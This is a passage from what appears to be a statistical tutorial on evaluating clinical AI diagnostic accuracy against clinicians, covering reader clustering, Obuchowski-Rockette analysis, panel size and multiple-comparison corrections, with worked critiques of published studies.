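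Preference for AMIE's written answers also differed by grade. In blinded comparisons with the case authors' own answers, consultants preferred AMIE's 36% of the time, fellows 55% and residents 67% (p = 0.0001). This difference is larger, and it remains significant if each clinician's judgments are only weakly correlated. Dividing the chi-squared statistic by the design effect gives p = 0.02 at an intraclass correlation of 0.05 and p = 0.10 at 0.10. Personal preferences for long or short answers could easily produce a correlation of 0.10. Sevgi and colleagues propose adapting AMIE's style to the user's experience, but nine people provide little evidence for that.

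### Multi-reader multi-case analysis

The design effect accounts for one kind of clustering, but clinical AI studies have two. Answers from the same clinician resemble each other, and so do answers about the same case, because several clinicians get the same hard cases wrong. Radiologists have worked on this problem for decades because, in their studies, several readers usually interpret the same scans, a design called multi-reader multi-case. The US Food and Drug Administration often recommends this design for testing new diagnostic technology, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*.

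A standard method of analysis takes its name from the statisticians Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe it for comparisons of two imaging methods, and the same model can compare clinicians working with and without AI. It starts with one accuracy score per clinician per condition and splits the score into parts:

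θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢⱼ is the score of clinician j in condition i, and μ is the overall average. τᵢ is the effect of the condition, which the study is meant to measure. Rⱼ is how much better or worse clinician j is than other clinicians, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is how much more or less that clinician benefits from the AI. The last term, εᵢⱼ, covers lapses by the clinician and chance differences in which cases the study included.

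The model differs from a textbook analysis because it lets the ε terms correlate. All clinicians read the same cases, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together. The method estimates three covariances, which measure how strongly these errors move together: Cov₁ for the same clinician in different conditions, Cov₂ for different clinicians in the same condition, and Cov₃ for different clinicians in different conditions. With r clinicians, the variance of the average difference between the two conditions is

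(2/r) × [V(τR) + V(ε) − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

where V(τR) and V(ε) are the variances of the two terms. Adding cases reduces V(ε) and the covariances, but it does nothing to V(τR), the variation in how much each clinician benefits. Only more clinicians can reduce that part. Adding clinicians without adding cases leaves a remainder of 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃). A study therefore needs enough of both.

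Researchers must also decide whether to treat the clinicians as fixed or random. If they're fixed, the conclusion applies only to the clinicians in the study, and V(τR) drops out of the formula. If they're random, they represent a larger population of similar clinicians, and V(τR) stays in. Hillis and Schartz illustrate the effect of this choice with data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two types of MRI scan. They calculated how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve, a measure of accuracy. It is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with the disease as more suspicious than one without it.

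| Radiologists | Treated as | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | fixed | 126 |
| 5 | random | 213 |
| 6 | random | 170 |
| 8 | random | 134 |
| 3 | random | more than 2,000 |

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for drawing conclusions about readers in general. With fewer than four, they advise treating the readers as fixed. A study with three consultants can then show that an AI did as well as those three, but it provides no statistical basis for claiming the same about consultants in general.

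Comparing grades takes more clinicians than comparing work with and without AI. When the same people work in both conditions, each person's general ability, Rⱼ, cancels out of the difference. It can't cancel in a comparison of residents with consultants, because nobody belongs to both groups. In the MRI example, eight radiologists were enough when each read both types of scan for about 134 patients. If different radiologists read each type, the study would need 20 radiologists, ten per group, for almost the same number of patients.

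Hillis and Schartz suggest the Wilcoxon rank-sum test as a simpler way to compare readers of different grades. It ranks all the clinicians by score and checks whether one grade's ranks are unusually high. There are 20 ways to divide six ranks between three juniors and three seniors. Even if all three seniors beat all three juniors, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, so three against three can never give a significant result at the 0.05 level. With four against four, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70 = 0.029.

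Researchers can also analyse the individual answers with a mixed model. The model predicts the log-odds that an answer is right:

log-odds(right) = a + b × AI + uⱼ + vₖ

The term b is the effect of AI assistance, uⱼ is the ability of clinician j, and vₖ is the easiness of case k. The model treats clinicians and cases as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies. A further term can let the benefit of AI differ between clinicians. Leaving it out has a similar effect to assuming that V(τR) is zero. With three clinicians, the model has only three values to estimate clinician variation from, so a mixed model can't make up for such a small panel.

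Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, used both a mixed model and the Obuchowski-Rockette method. Six radiologists read 258 breast ultrasound examinations without AI and again two weeks later with the commercial program Vis-BUS. Their accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, with p = 0.061 in the mixed model. Treating the 1,548 readings in each condition as independent would have given p = 0.0006. Accounting for clustering doesn't make every effect disappear, since the Obuchowski-Rockette analysis found a significant gain in the area under the curve, from 0.921 to 0.953 (p = 0.002). The panel would still be a poor basis for claims about seniority, because three of the radiologists had one year of experience and the others had 14, 17 and 38.

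Treating readers as fixed can hide this kind of uncertainty, even when researchers have good reasons to do so. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, four thoracic radiologists and one resident rated the quality of chest scans. The researchers treated the five as fixed because there were so few of them, then repeated the analysis with readers as random. The intervals widened, and the difference between two reconstruction methods on full-dose scans was no longer significant for two of the quality questions.

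### One AI answer counted three times

An analysis can give clinicians' answers too much weight by ignoring clustering, and it can give an AI's answers too much weight by repeating them. Three clinicians saw each AMIE vignette, so a data table with one row per clinician answer has 300 rows and repeats AMIE's single answer to each vignette three times. AMIE's accuracy calculated from all 300 rows is correct, but its confidence interval is too narrow by a factor of about √3.

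This probably explains why AMIE's published intervals are too narrow, and a recalculation of their limits supports it. Resampling 100 answers can only produce whole percentages, but three of the six limits that Sevgi and colleagues report for AMIE's overall top-1, top-2 and top-3 accuracy are 78.7%, 87.7% and 88.7%, which correspond to 236, 263 and 266 out of 300. The published top-1 interval is 8.3 percentage points wide, while the Wilson interval for AMIE's 100 answers is 14.6 points wide.

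The top-1 result for the four eye tumour cases shows the same pattern. Its published interval of 25% to 75% matches what resampling six right answers out of 12 gives. Resampling two right answers out of four gives 0% to 100%, because about 6% of resamples contain no right answers and another 6% contain only right answers.

Copied answers also distort significance tests. Sevgi and colleagues report that AMIE's accuracy differed between subspecialties, with p below 0.05. If each answer counts once, the published scores give a chi-squared statistic of 16.4 and p = 0.058. Counting each answer three times triples the statistic to 49.3 and lowers p to far below 0.001. The test is approximate with groups of four or five cases, so 0.058 is a rough value, but the evidence that AMIE has strong and weak subspecialties is much weaker than the reported result implies.

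The remedy is to resample vignettes instead of rows. Each vignette drawn brings AMIE's one answer and all three clinicians' answers with it, which keeps the number of patients at 100 and preserves the pairing between AMIE and the clinicians. This method treats the clinicians as fixed. Resampling them as well works with large panels, but three people allow only ten combinations, and one resample in nine would consist of the same person three times.

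Running the AI several times on each case has a similar problem. Three runs of AMIE on each vignette would have produced 300 real answers and shown how much its answers vary from run to run, but the runs would mostly agree with one another. At an intraclass correlation of 0.8 between runs on the same vignette, the design effect is 2.6, so the 300 answers would carry about as much information as 115 independent answers.

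### How many clinicians published studies use

Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies in which radiologists and other doctors read cancer scans with and without AI. The University of Oxford team found a median of 5.5 readers per study and reported a range of 2 to 18, although their table also lists a study with 25. Seven studies had only two readers. In two of these, one on parotid gland tumours and one on prostate cancer, the readers were one "junior" and one "senior" radiologist, so any difference between the grades is a difference between two people.

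The review also tried to compare experience levels across the thirteen studies that reported enough detail about individual readers. It sorted the readers into three groups, with less than five years of experience, five to nine years, and ten or more. Many studies had just one reader in a group, which Zhao and colleagues say may confound the comparison. They call for studies with several readers at each level.

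A panel can represent a grade only if researchers agree on how to define it. The review's table includes a "junior" radiologist with 13 years of experience in a study of ovarian tumours, while a prostate study put everyone with more than three years in its "high" group. Pooling studies by these labels would mix readers with different levels of experience, so the larger sample would add no information about any one kind of reader.

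*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), ranks an AI against junior, middle-grade and senior physicians, with only three physicians in each grade. The AI, RareSeek-R1, is a language model for diagnosing rare diseases, built from a version of DeepSeek-R1. The model and the nine physicians diagnosed the same 110 patients from their health records.

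| | Answers | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Junior physicians | 330 | 37.6% |
| Middle-grade physicians | 330 | 47.9% |
| Senior physicians | 330 | 57.6% |
| RareSeek-R1 alone | 110 | 47.3% |
| RareSeek-R1 with a medical knowledge base | 110 | 58.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model alone performs like a middle-grade physician and approaches senior level when it can look up facts in the knowledge base. The uncertainty in the model's own scores already makes this ranking doubtful. Alone, it gave 52 correct answers out of 110, and the Wilson interval for that score, 38.2% to 56.5%, covers nearly the whole distance from the junior average to the senior one. With the knowledge base, the interval is 48.8% to 67.0%.

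The grade averages are even less certain. If the three senior physicians' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for senior physicians in general would run from about 33% to 82%, which includes the average of every grade in the study and both of the model's results. With the same spread among juniors, even the 20-point gap between juniors and seniors would give only p = 0.07 in a t-test on the six physicians' scores. The three averages rise with seniority, as expected, but if the grades were equally good, they would still fall in that order one time in six.

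Two weeks later, the same nine physicians reviewed the 110 records again with the model's suggestions. Accuracy rose to 54.5% for the juniors, 59.7% for the middle grade and 67.0% for the seniors. Each physician serves as their own comparison, so differences in general ability cancel out. But the study sampled only three physicians from each grade, so these gains are weak evidence of how much doctors of each grade benefit on average.

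### A panel of 263 clinicians

A seniority difference is measurable when the panel is large enough. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence versus 263 pediatric clinicians for childhood exanthems* (Gençeli, Metin Akcan and colleagues, 2026), 107 paediatric residents and 156 specialists answered a multiple-choice question on each of the same 61 cases of childhood illness with a rash, using a photograph and clinical information. The specialists' median score was 46 out of 61 (95% interval 44.8 to 47.2) and the residents' was 41 (39.2 to 42.8), a difference of about eight percentage points (p < 0.001).

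The study also shows how much clinicians of the same grade differ. The middle half of the specialists scored between 42 and 50 out of 61, and the middle half of the residents between 36 and 46. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, the standard deviations are 9.7 and 12.2 percentage points, close to the 10 points in the example of three consultants. Part of that spread is chance, because each clinician answered only 61 questions. Allowing for this gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.03 for specialists and 0.05 for residents. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the value of 0.05 is realistic for a diagnostic test.

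With this much variation, comparisons based on small panels would often put the two groups in the wrong order. If researchers repeatedly drew three residents and three specialists at random from these groups, the residents would have the higher average about 18% of the time. Residents outscored consultants in the AMIE study, but a study of that size could easily find this even if consultants were better overall.

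Gençeli and colleagues also split the residents by year of training. The median scores from the first year to the fourth were 40, 37, 41 and 45. Fourth-year residents did significantly better than first- and second-year residents. The dip in the second year, which had 17 residents, is probably noise. The formula the researchers used for the specialists and residents as a whole gives a margin of about four questions on either side of both the first-year and second-year medians.

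A large panel also allows a better comparison with AI, although there are still only 61 cases. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered 53 correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 50 and Microsoft Copilot 44. Gençeli and colleagues placed ChatGPT and Gemini above the specialists because their scores exceeded the upper limit of the interval for the specialists' median. But that interval only reflects which clinicians were sampled, and the models' scores depend on which cases were sampled. Gemini's score has a Wilson interval of 70.5% to 89.6%, which includes the specialists' median of 75.4%. ChatGPT's interval, 76.2% to 93.2%, lies just above it. Comparing the models and the clinicians case by case would be more precise, since both faced the same questions.

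Although Gemini scored above the median specialist, a quarter of specialists scored 50 or more, which matched or exceeded Gemini's score. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers acknowledge that more engaged clinicians may have been more likely to take part. A larger sample of volunteers would show more precisely how volunteers perform, but it would not remove that bias.

Even with 263 clinicians, the study had too few patients to measure accuracy reliably for individual diseases. It included only two cases of parvovirus B19 infection, a common cause of rash in children. ChatGPT diagnosed both, Gemini one and Copilot neither, so their accuracies were 100%, 50% and 0%.

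## What happens when many subgroups are compared at once

In an evaluation with ten specialties, a striking result can arise by chance in any of the ten, and readers tend to remember the most striking one. The number of false findings grows with the number of comparisons, even if every calculation is correct. This problem is called multiplicity, and it adds to the uncertainty in each small subgroup and each small panel.

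### The chance of at least one false positive

A false positive is a significant result where no true difference exists. At the usual threshold of p below 0.05, a single test of a non-existent difference gives a false positive 5% of the time and avoids one 95% of the time. If a study runs k independent tests and no true differences exist, the chance of avoiding a false positive every time is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one is therefore

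1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |

Studies quickly reach this many comparisons. Testing the AI against clinicians in ten specialties and at three grades takes 13 comparisons. Reporting both top-1 and top-3 accuracy doubles that to 26, for which the formula gives a 74% chance of at least one false positive. Combining specialty with grade would add more.

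Real comparisons are rarely independent, because the same clinicians often answer the cases in every specialty. If the panel happens to be weak, the AI looks good in every specialty at once. This correlation makes a study less likely to have at least one false positive than the formula for independent comparisons gives, but the average number of false positives per study stays the same, so studies that have any tend to have several. Several significant results in the same direction can then seem to confirm one another when they all come from the same weak panel.

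### The best and worst of ten identical specialties

Noise can also mislead readers of a table that contains no tests. Suppose that an AI is truly 80% accurate and clinicians are truly 70% accurate in all ten specialties. The study has 30 cases per specialty for the AI and 30 different ones for the clinicians, all independent. The true AI advantage is 10 points everywhere, and the standard error of the advantage measured in one specialty is

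√(0.8 × 0.2/30 + 0.7 × 0.3/30) = 11.1 points

For the clinicians to appear ahead in a specialty, the result has to fall 10 points below the truth, which is 0.9 standard errors. On the normal curve, this happens about 18% of the time, so the chance that it happens in at least one of the ten specialties is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 87%. The normal curve ignores ties, which are common with 30 cases. Exact binomial probabilities give the clinicians a 15% chance of leading in a given specialty and an 8% chance of tying, so they lead in at least one specialty in 79% of studies.

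The gap between specialties is just as misleading. The largest of ten values drawn from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, and the smallest is 1.54 below it. So even if the AI's true effect were the same in all ten specialties, the best would show an advantage of about 27 points and the worst a disadvantage of about 7, a gap of 34 points.

| Cases per specialty, each side | Clinicians ahead in a given specialty | Clinicians ahead in at least one of ten | Average best result | Average worst result | Average gap |
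|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18% | 87% | +27 points | −7 points | 34 points |
| 100 | 5% | 40% | +19 points | +1 point | 19 points |
| 300 | 0.2% | 2% | +15 points | +5 points | 11 points |

A researcher who tests the best of ten identical specialties against the worst, ignoring how the two were chosen, will get a significant result in more than half of studies, whatever their size. More cases shrink the gap between the two specialties, but they shrink its standard error by the same factor. With 30 cases per specialty, the standard error is 15.7 points, so a gap of 34 points gives p = 0.03. With 300 cases, the gap and its standard error are both smaller, and p is still 0.03. Tukey's range test, which allows for the selection, would require a gap of about 50 points with 30 cases per specialty.

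### Star signs in the ISIS-2 trial

A well-known warning about subgroups comes from a trial of heart attack treatment. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those on placebo tablets, a 23% reduction in the odds of vascular death (p < 0.00001).

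*The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, from Testing Treatments, reports that The Lancet's editors wanted a table of subgroup results from an aspirin trial, and the researchers agreed on condition that its first line compared patients by birth sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for patients born under Gemini or Libra, which was not significant, and to cut them by 28% for patients born under the other ten signs (p < 0.00001). The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group (EBCTCG) in Oxford includes the same example in a table of effects produced by chance, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo among Gemini and Libra patients.

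Chance alone could explain this result. Each star sign had about 150 of the trial's 1,820 vascular deaths. If aspirin worked equally well for everybody, the chance that it would look harmful for a given sign was about 6%, and the chance that it would for at least one of the twelve was more than half. An ordinary test of Gemini and Libra against the other signs would give p of about 0.002. But the twelve signs contain 66 pairs, and nobody would have chosen this one in advance. Multiplying 0.002 by 66 to correct for this gives p of about 0.13.

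An earlier trial by the same group, ISIS-1, tested the drug atenolol after heart attacks. EBCTCG reports that the drug significantly reduced deaths in the first two days only among patients born under Leo, cutting their mortality by 71%. It significantly reduced deaths in the first week only among those born under Scorpio.

A chance subgroup result can sound convincing when the subgroup is defined by a medical trait instead of a star sign. In ISIS-2, aspirin also appeared not to work in patients with diabetes or a previous heart attack, and these differences were about as large as the astrological one. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group dismissed both results. For example, aspirin significantly reduced further heart attacks in patients who had already had one, so it was implausible that it failed to prevent deaths among them. The group described its own subgroup analyses as "evidence that such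 analyses are potentially misleading". It took the overall result as the best estimate of the effect in each star sign. Statisticians develop this idea further in shrinkage methods.

A finding that an AI beats doctors in every specialty except rheumatology resembles the star-sign result in ISIS-2, but with far less data behind it. The trial had 297 deaths among patients born under Gemini or Libra, while a specialty in a clinical AI study may have 14 cases.

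### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Statisticians correct for multiple comparisons by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Suppose a study compares an AI with clinicians in ten specialties and obtains p-values of 0.003, 0.009, 0.014, 0.041, 0.08, 0.15, 0.27, 0.44, 0.63 and 0.86. Without a correction, the differences in four specialties are significant at the 0.05 level.

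The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each p-value has to be at or below 0.05/10 = 0.005, so only the first specialty passes. Each test then has at most a 0.5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive in ten tests is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

The Holm correction uses a threshold that loosens step by step:

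1. Sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/10 = 0.005. The first value, 0.003, passes.
2. Compare the next with 0.05/9 = 0.0056. The second value, 0.009, fails.
3. Stop at the first failure. All the larger p-values fail too.

Holm therefore also finds one significant specialty. In other data it can find more than Bonferroni, and it never finds fewer. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose seven of the ten specialties have no true difference. Holm can test at most three others before it reaches one of these seven, so it divides 0.05 by at least seven at that point. A false positive then requires at least one of the seven p-values to be at or below 0.05/7, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

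The Benjamini-Hochberg correction gives each p-value a threshold that depends on its rank. The threshold is 1 × 0.05/10 for the smallest, 2 × 0.05/10 for the second smallest, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The researcher finds the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold. That specialty and all those with smaller p-values are significant. Here the third p-value, 0.014, is below its threshold of 0.015. The fourth, 0.041, is above its threshold of 0.020, and all the larger ones are above theirs, so three specialties are significant. If the second p-value had been 0.012, above its threshold of 0.010, that specialty would still have been significant, because the third p-value is below its threshold.

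| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.005 (passes) | 0.0050 (passes) | 0.005 (passes) |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0056 (stop) | 0.010 (passes) |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 (passes) |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | 0.15 to 0.86 | 0.005 | 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

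A rough calculation shows where the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds come from. If none of the ten specialties had a true difference, an average of 10 × 0.015 = 0.15 p-values would fall at or below 0.015 by chance. The study found three, so the estimated share of chance findings among them is 0.15/3, or 5%.

### What each correction promises and what it costs

Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests. They suit a study whose individual findings will be acted on directly, for example if a hospital plans to switch off an AI in any specialty where it does worse than the doctors. Holm is the better choice for p-values, but Bonferroni converts easily into confidence intervals. With ten subgroups, each 95% interval becomes a 99.5% interval and extends 2.81 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96.

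Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the significant results. With a 5% limit, one of three significant specialties in a particular study may still be a false positive, because the limit applies to the average over many studies. The method suits a search for specialties that deserve a larger follow-up study. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some common kinds of positive correlation, while Bonferroni and Holm work under any correlation.

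All three corrections reduce power, the chance of detecting a real difference. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold has 50% power at Bonferroni's threshold for ten tests. To have 80% power to detect a true difference between 80% and 70% accuracy in one specialty, a study needs about 290 cases per side at the 0.05 threshold and about 490 at Bonferroni's.

Subgroups of 30 cases a side have little power even before correction. In the example of the ten identical specialties, the chance of finding a significant AI advantage in any given specialty is about 15% without a correction and 3% with Bonferroni. An uncorrected study would typically find a significant advantage in one or two specialties and none in the rest, although the AI is 10 points better in all ten. With Bonferroni, about three-quarters of such studies would find no significant advantage in any specialty. Pooling the specialties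 gives 300 cases a side and 81% power.

Correcting for multiple comparisons only protects against false positives. In ISIS-2, concluding that aspirin doesn't work for people born under Gemini or Libra would have been a false negative. Corrections never make p-values smaller, so none could have prevented that mistake.

The number of significant results also depends on which tests are corrected together. If the study of ten specialties had included ten more, all with large p-values, Bonferroni's threshold would fall to 0.0025 and no specialty would be significant under any of the three methods. If the researchers reported only the five specialties with the smallest p-values and corrected for five tests, three specialties would be significant under Holm's method instead of one. Researchers therefore have to decide which comparisons to include before they see the results.

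### Three versions of one meta-analysis

Corrections for multiple comparisons assume that each p-value is right, so they don't fix one that was calculated wrongly. In the AMIE study, for example, counting each AMIE answer three times gives a p-value for differences between eye subspecialties that would stay below 0.001 even after a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests.

A meta-analysis by Hirotaka Takita and colleagues in Osaka shows how much p-values for specialties can depend on the method. It combines published studies that tested generative AI (mostly language models such as GPT-4) on diagnosis. It estimates how much AI accuracy in each specialty differs from accuracy in general medicine, after adjusting for other study features such as the type of task. AI's advantage over clinicians may vary more or less across specialties than its accuracy does.

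None of the three versions of Takita and colleagues' meta-analysis describes a correction for multiple comparisons. *Diagnostic Performance of Generative AI and Physicians* (Takita, Walston and colleagues, 2024), a preprint posted in January 2024, covers 54 studies and 16 specialties besides general medicine. Two months later, *Diagnostic Performance Comparison between Generative AI and Physicians* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same 54 studies with a revised statistical model. The journal version, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025), covers 83 studies.

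The table lists every specialty that stood out in at least one version. The difference is AI accuracy in that specialty minus AI accuracy in general medicine, as estimated in January 2024.

| Specialty | Studies in 2024 | Difference, points | p, January 2024 | p, March 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrinology | 1 | −42.0 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | not significant |
| Rheumatology | 1 | −41.4 | 0.029 | 0.013 | not significant |
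| Psychiatry | 1 | −25.2 | 0.179 | 0.012 | not significant |
| Radiology | 10 | −24.9 | 0.002 | not listed as significant | not significant |
| Neurology | 3 | −21.7 | 0.03 | 0.030 | not significant |
| Gynaecology | 1 | +34.4 | 0.055 | < 0.001 | not significant |
| Paediatrics | 1 | +34.3 | 0.05 | < 0.001 | not significant |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 1 | +34.1 | 0.053 | < 0.001 | not significant |
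| Plastic surgery | 1 | +28.5 | 0.131 | 0.002 | not significant |
| Otolaryngology | 1 | +26.7 | 0.214 | 0.004 | not significant |
| Urology | 1 | +25.3 | 0.18 | not listed as significant | p < 0.001 |
| Dermatology | 3 | −7.4 | 0.518 | not listed as significant | p < 0.001 |

Four specialties stood out in January 2024, nine in March and two in 2025. Neither of the two in 2025 was among the ten different specialties that stood out in 2024.

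No new data were added between January and March. The estimates for the nine specialties were almost unchanged, but the intervals around most of them became narrower. For paediatrics, the interval ran from −0.1 to 68.7 points in January and from 17.3 to 51.4 in March. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not have solved this, because six of the nine March findings pass a Holm correction for 16 specialties, and all six were gone a year later.

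For most of these specialties, the comparison is between single studies. The "endocrinology" result comes from 20 cases in a study of two rare inherited fever diseases, and the "paediatrics" result from 30 cases in which ChatGPT had to predict genes that predispose to cancer. The otolaryngology study had seven cases. Six of the ten specialties from 2024 still had only the same single study in 2025, so their results changed because of the rest of the data and the analysis. Urology's result became significant although it still came from the same study of 306 cases. The labels also changed. A study of 100 neuroradiology cases was the largest of the three neurology studies in 2024 but counted as radiology in 2025.

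Takita and colleagues warn that the urology finding depends on one study. For dermatology, they suggest that AI did well because the specialty is visual and AI is good at recognising patterns. That explanation fits the studies poorly, since two of the four tested GPT-3.5, which reads only text. Plausible explanations are easy to find for almost any specialty, and the 2024 versions of the paper would have needed different ones. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Large-Scale Meta-Analysis Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Generative AI and Physicians* (2025), a news item about the journal paper, more cautiously reports that accuracy did not differ substantially between specialties.

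### Rankings that change with the specialty

Ranking several AI models within each specialty multiplies the comparisons again. *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 168 studies in a network meta-analysis, which compares models that were never tested together by linking them through other models. If one study compares models A and B and another compares B and C, the two together give an estimate for A against C.

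The researchers ranked the models with a score called SUCRA, which is 1 for a model that is certain to be the best and 0 for one that is certain to be the worst. On objective questions, meaning exam questions with fixed answers, the top model overall was ChatGPT-4o. The rankings within six fields looked different:

| Field | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmology | Aeyeconsult (0.83) | ChatGPT-4 (0.63) | PaLM2 (0.55) |
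| Orthopaedics | Bard (0.72) | People (0.68) | Bing Chat (0.47) |
| Urology | Bing Chat (0.79) | People (0.66) | ChatGPT-4 (0.59) |
| Dentistry | ChatGPT-4 (0.95) | Bard (0.71) | Gemini (0.55) |
| Oncology | ChatGPT-4 (0.900) | ChatGPT-4o (0.900) | Claude (0.72) |
| Radiology | ChatGPT-4o (0.91) | ChatGPT-4 (0.78) | Claude 3 Opus (0.69) |

Five different models came first in the six fields. Chance alone would produce different winners, because some model comes first in each field even if none is better than the others. If ten models were equally accurate and the results in the six fields were independent, the chance that the same model would win all six would be 1 in 100,000. The different winners are therefore not enough to show that an orthopaedic department should use Bard and a urology department Bing Chat.

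Bard's overall SUCRA on objective questions was 0.44, compared with 0.73 for Bing Chat and 0.81 for ChatGPT-4. Its results varied widely between studies. Wang and colleagues mention one in which it answered all 120 questions correctly, and another in which it scored 76% against 83% for ChatGPT-4. In a field with few studies, a single result like the first can put a model at the top of the ranking. SUCRA also doesn't show how large the differences are, since a model that is almost certainly better by one point gets nearly the same score as one that is better by 20.

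Some of the pattern is probably real. ChatGPT-4 ranked in the top three in five of the six fields, which would be unlikely if all the models were equal. Aeyeconsult is a chatbot built for ophthalmology, so there was reason to expect it to lead in that field before anyone saw the data. Newer models have replaced all of these, and their rankings call for the same caution.

### Nine models against three grades of radiologist

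Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support*, corrected their p-values. They asked nine language models and nine radiologists 50 yes-or-no questions about breast cancer guidelines. Three radiologists were residents with one to five years of experience, three were fellows with five to ten, and three were attending physicians with more than ten. Each model answered every question three times and each radiologist answered once, so each model and each grade of radiologist had a score from 0 to 3 on every question.

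The researchers compared each of nine models with each of three grades, which gives 27 comparisons. They did this for the 26 clinical questions, the 24 radiology questions and the full set, making 81 overlapping comparisons, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The table shows how many of the nine models differed significantly from each grade.

| Questions | Attending physicians | Fellows | Residents |
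|---|---|---|---|
| 26 clinical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 radiology | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| All 50 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

All 14 significant differences favour the model, and 11 of them are against the fellows, the middle grade. Those 11 comparisons all use the same three fellows, so if these three did badly by chance, every model would look better against fellows. The 11 results are therefore weaker evidence that language models beat fellows in particular than their number suggests. On the radiology questions, the fellows gave about 49 correct answers out of 72, the residents 60 and the attending physicians 59. This difference of 10 or 11 answers, with three people per grade, accounts for most of the pattern.

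The correction could not deal with this because of how the researchers calculated the p-values. They ran the Wilcoxon rank-sum test on the question scores, treating the radiologists as fixed, so the p-values apply only to these nine people. The test is also unpaired, although the models and the radiologists answered the same questions.

The results don't support a claim about seniority either. None of the differences between the three grades was significant after correction (lowest p = 0.07), and residents and attending physicians had identical scores on the full set. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT and Claude models outperform junior doctors, although only one of the nine models significantly outperformed the residents. Elsewhere they call the comparisons between grades preliminary because the groups were small.

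It also matters which p-values the researchers corrected together. The Benjamini-Hochberg method often gives the same corrected value to p-values that are next to each other in rank, and in the published tables these repeats appear mostly within a single grade's column. This suggests that the researchers corrected about ten comparisons at a time instead of 27 or 81.

### Subgroups large enough for Bonferroni

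Strict corrections for multiple comparisons are practical when subgroups are large. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. The study had no clinician panel and compared the model's accuracy between groups of patients and images.

The researchers examined 17 subgroups defined by recorded traits such as age, sex, race, body weight and the angle of the X-ray. An algorithm found another 15 by grouping similar images. The researchers compared each subgroup with the remaining images, applied a Bonferroni correction and reported Wilson intervals for accuracy. Accuracy differed significantly in 8 of the 17 recorded subgroups and 11 of the 15 found by the algorithm.

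The subgroup of patients with morbid obesity, the smallest of the 17, still had 711 images. The model was 81% accurate on them and 87% accurate overall. That gap is nearly five standard errors, so it would stay significant even after correcting for 128 tests (32 subgroups on four performance measures). With 30 images, the same gap would be about one standard error.

Bissoto and colleagues also had their algorithm learn how to form subgroups from one set of images, then measured accuracy on another. A group that looked bad in the first set only by chance would not be expected to look bad in the second.

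The researchers switched to the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method to describe what the images in each discovered group had in common. They tested every group against every recorded trait and reported a trait only if the association was both statistically significant and reasonably strong. A false positive there does little harm, because it adds one wrong trait to a description. They kept the stricter method for claims that the model fails a group of patients, because a false claim of that kind could lead a hospital to withhold the model from those patients.

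These p-values still assume that the images are independent. Some patients have several X-rays, so the published intervals are somewhat too narrow. The largest gaps, at nearly five standard errors, would probably remain significant if the calculation grouped images by patient, but findings close to the threshold might not.

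## Testing whether the AI's effect really differs between subgroups

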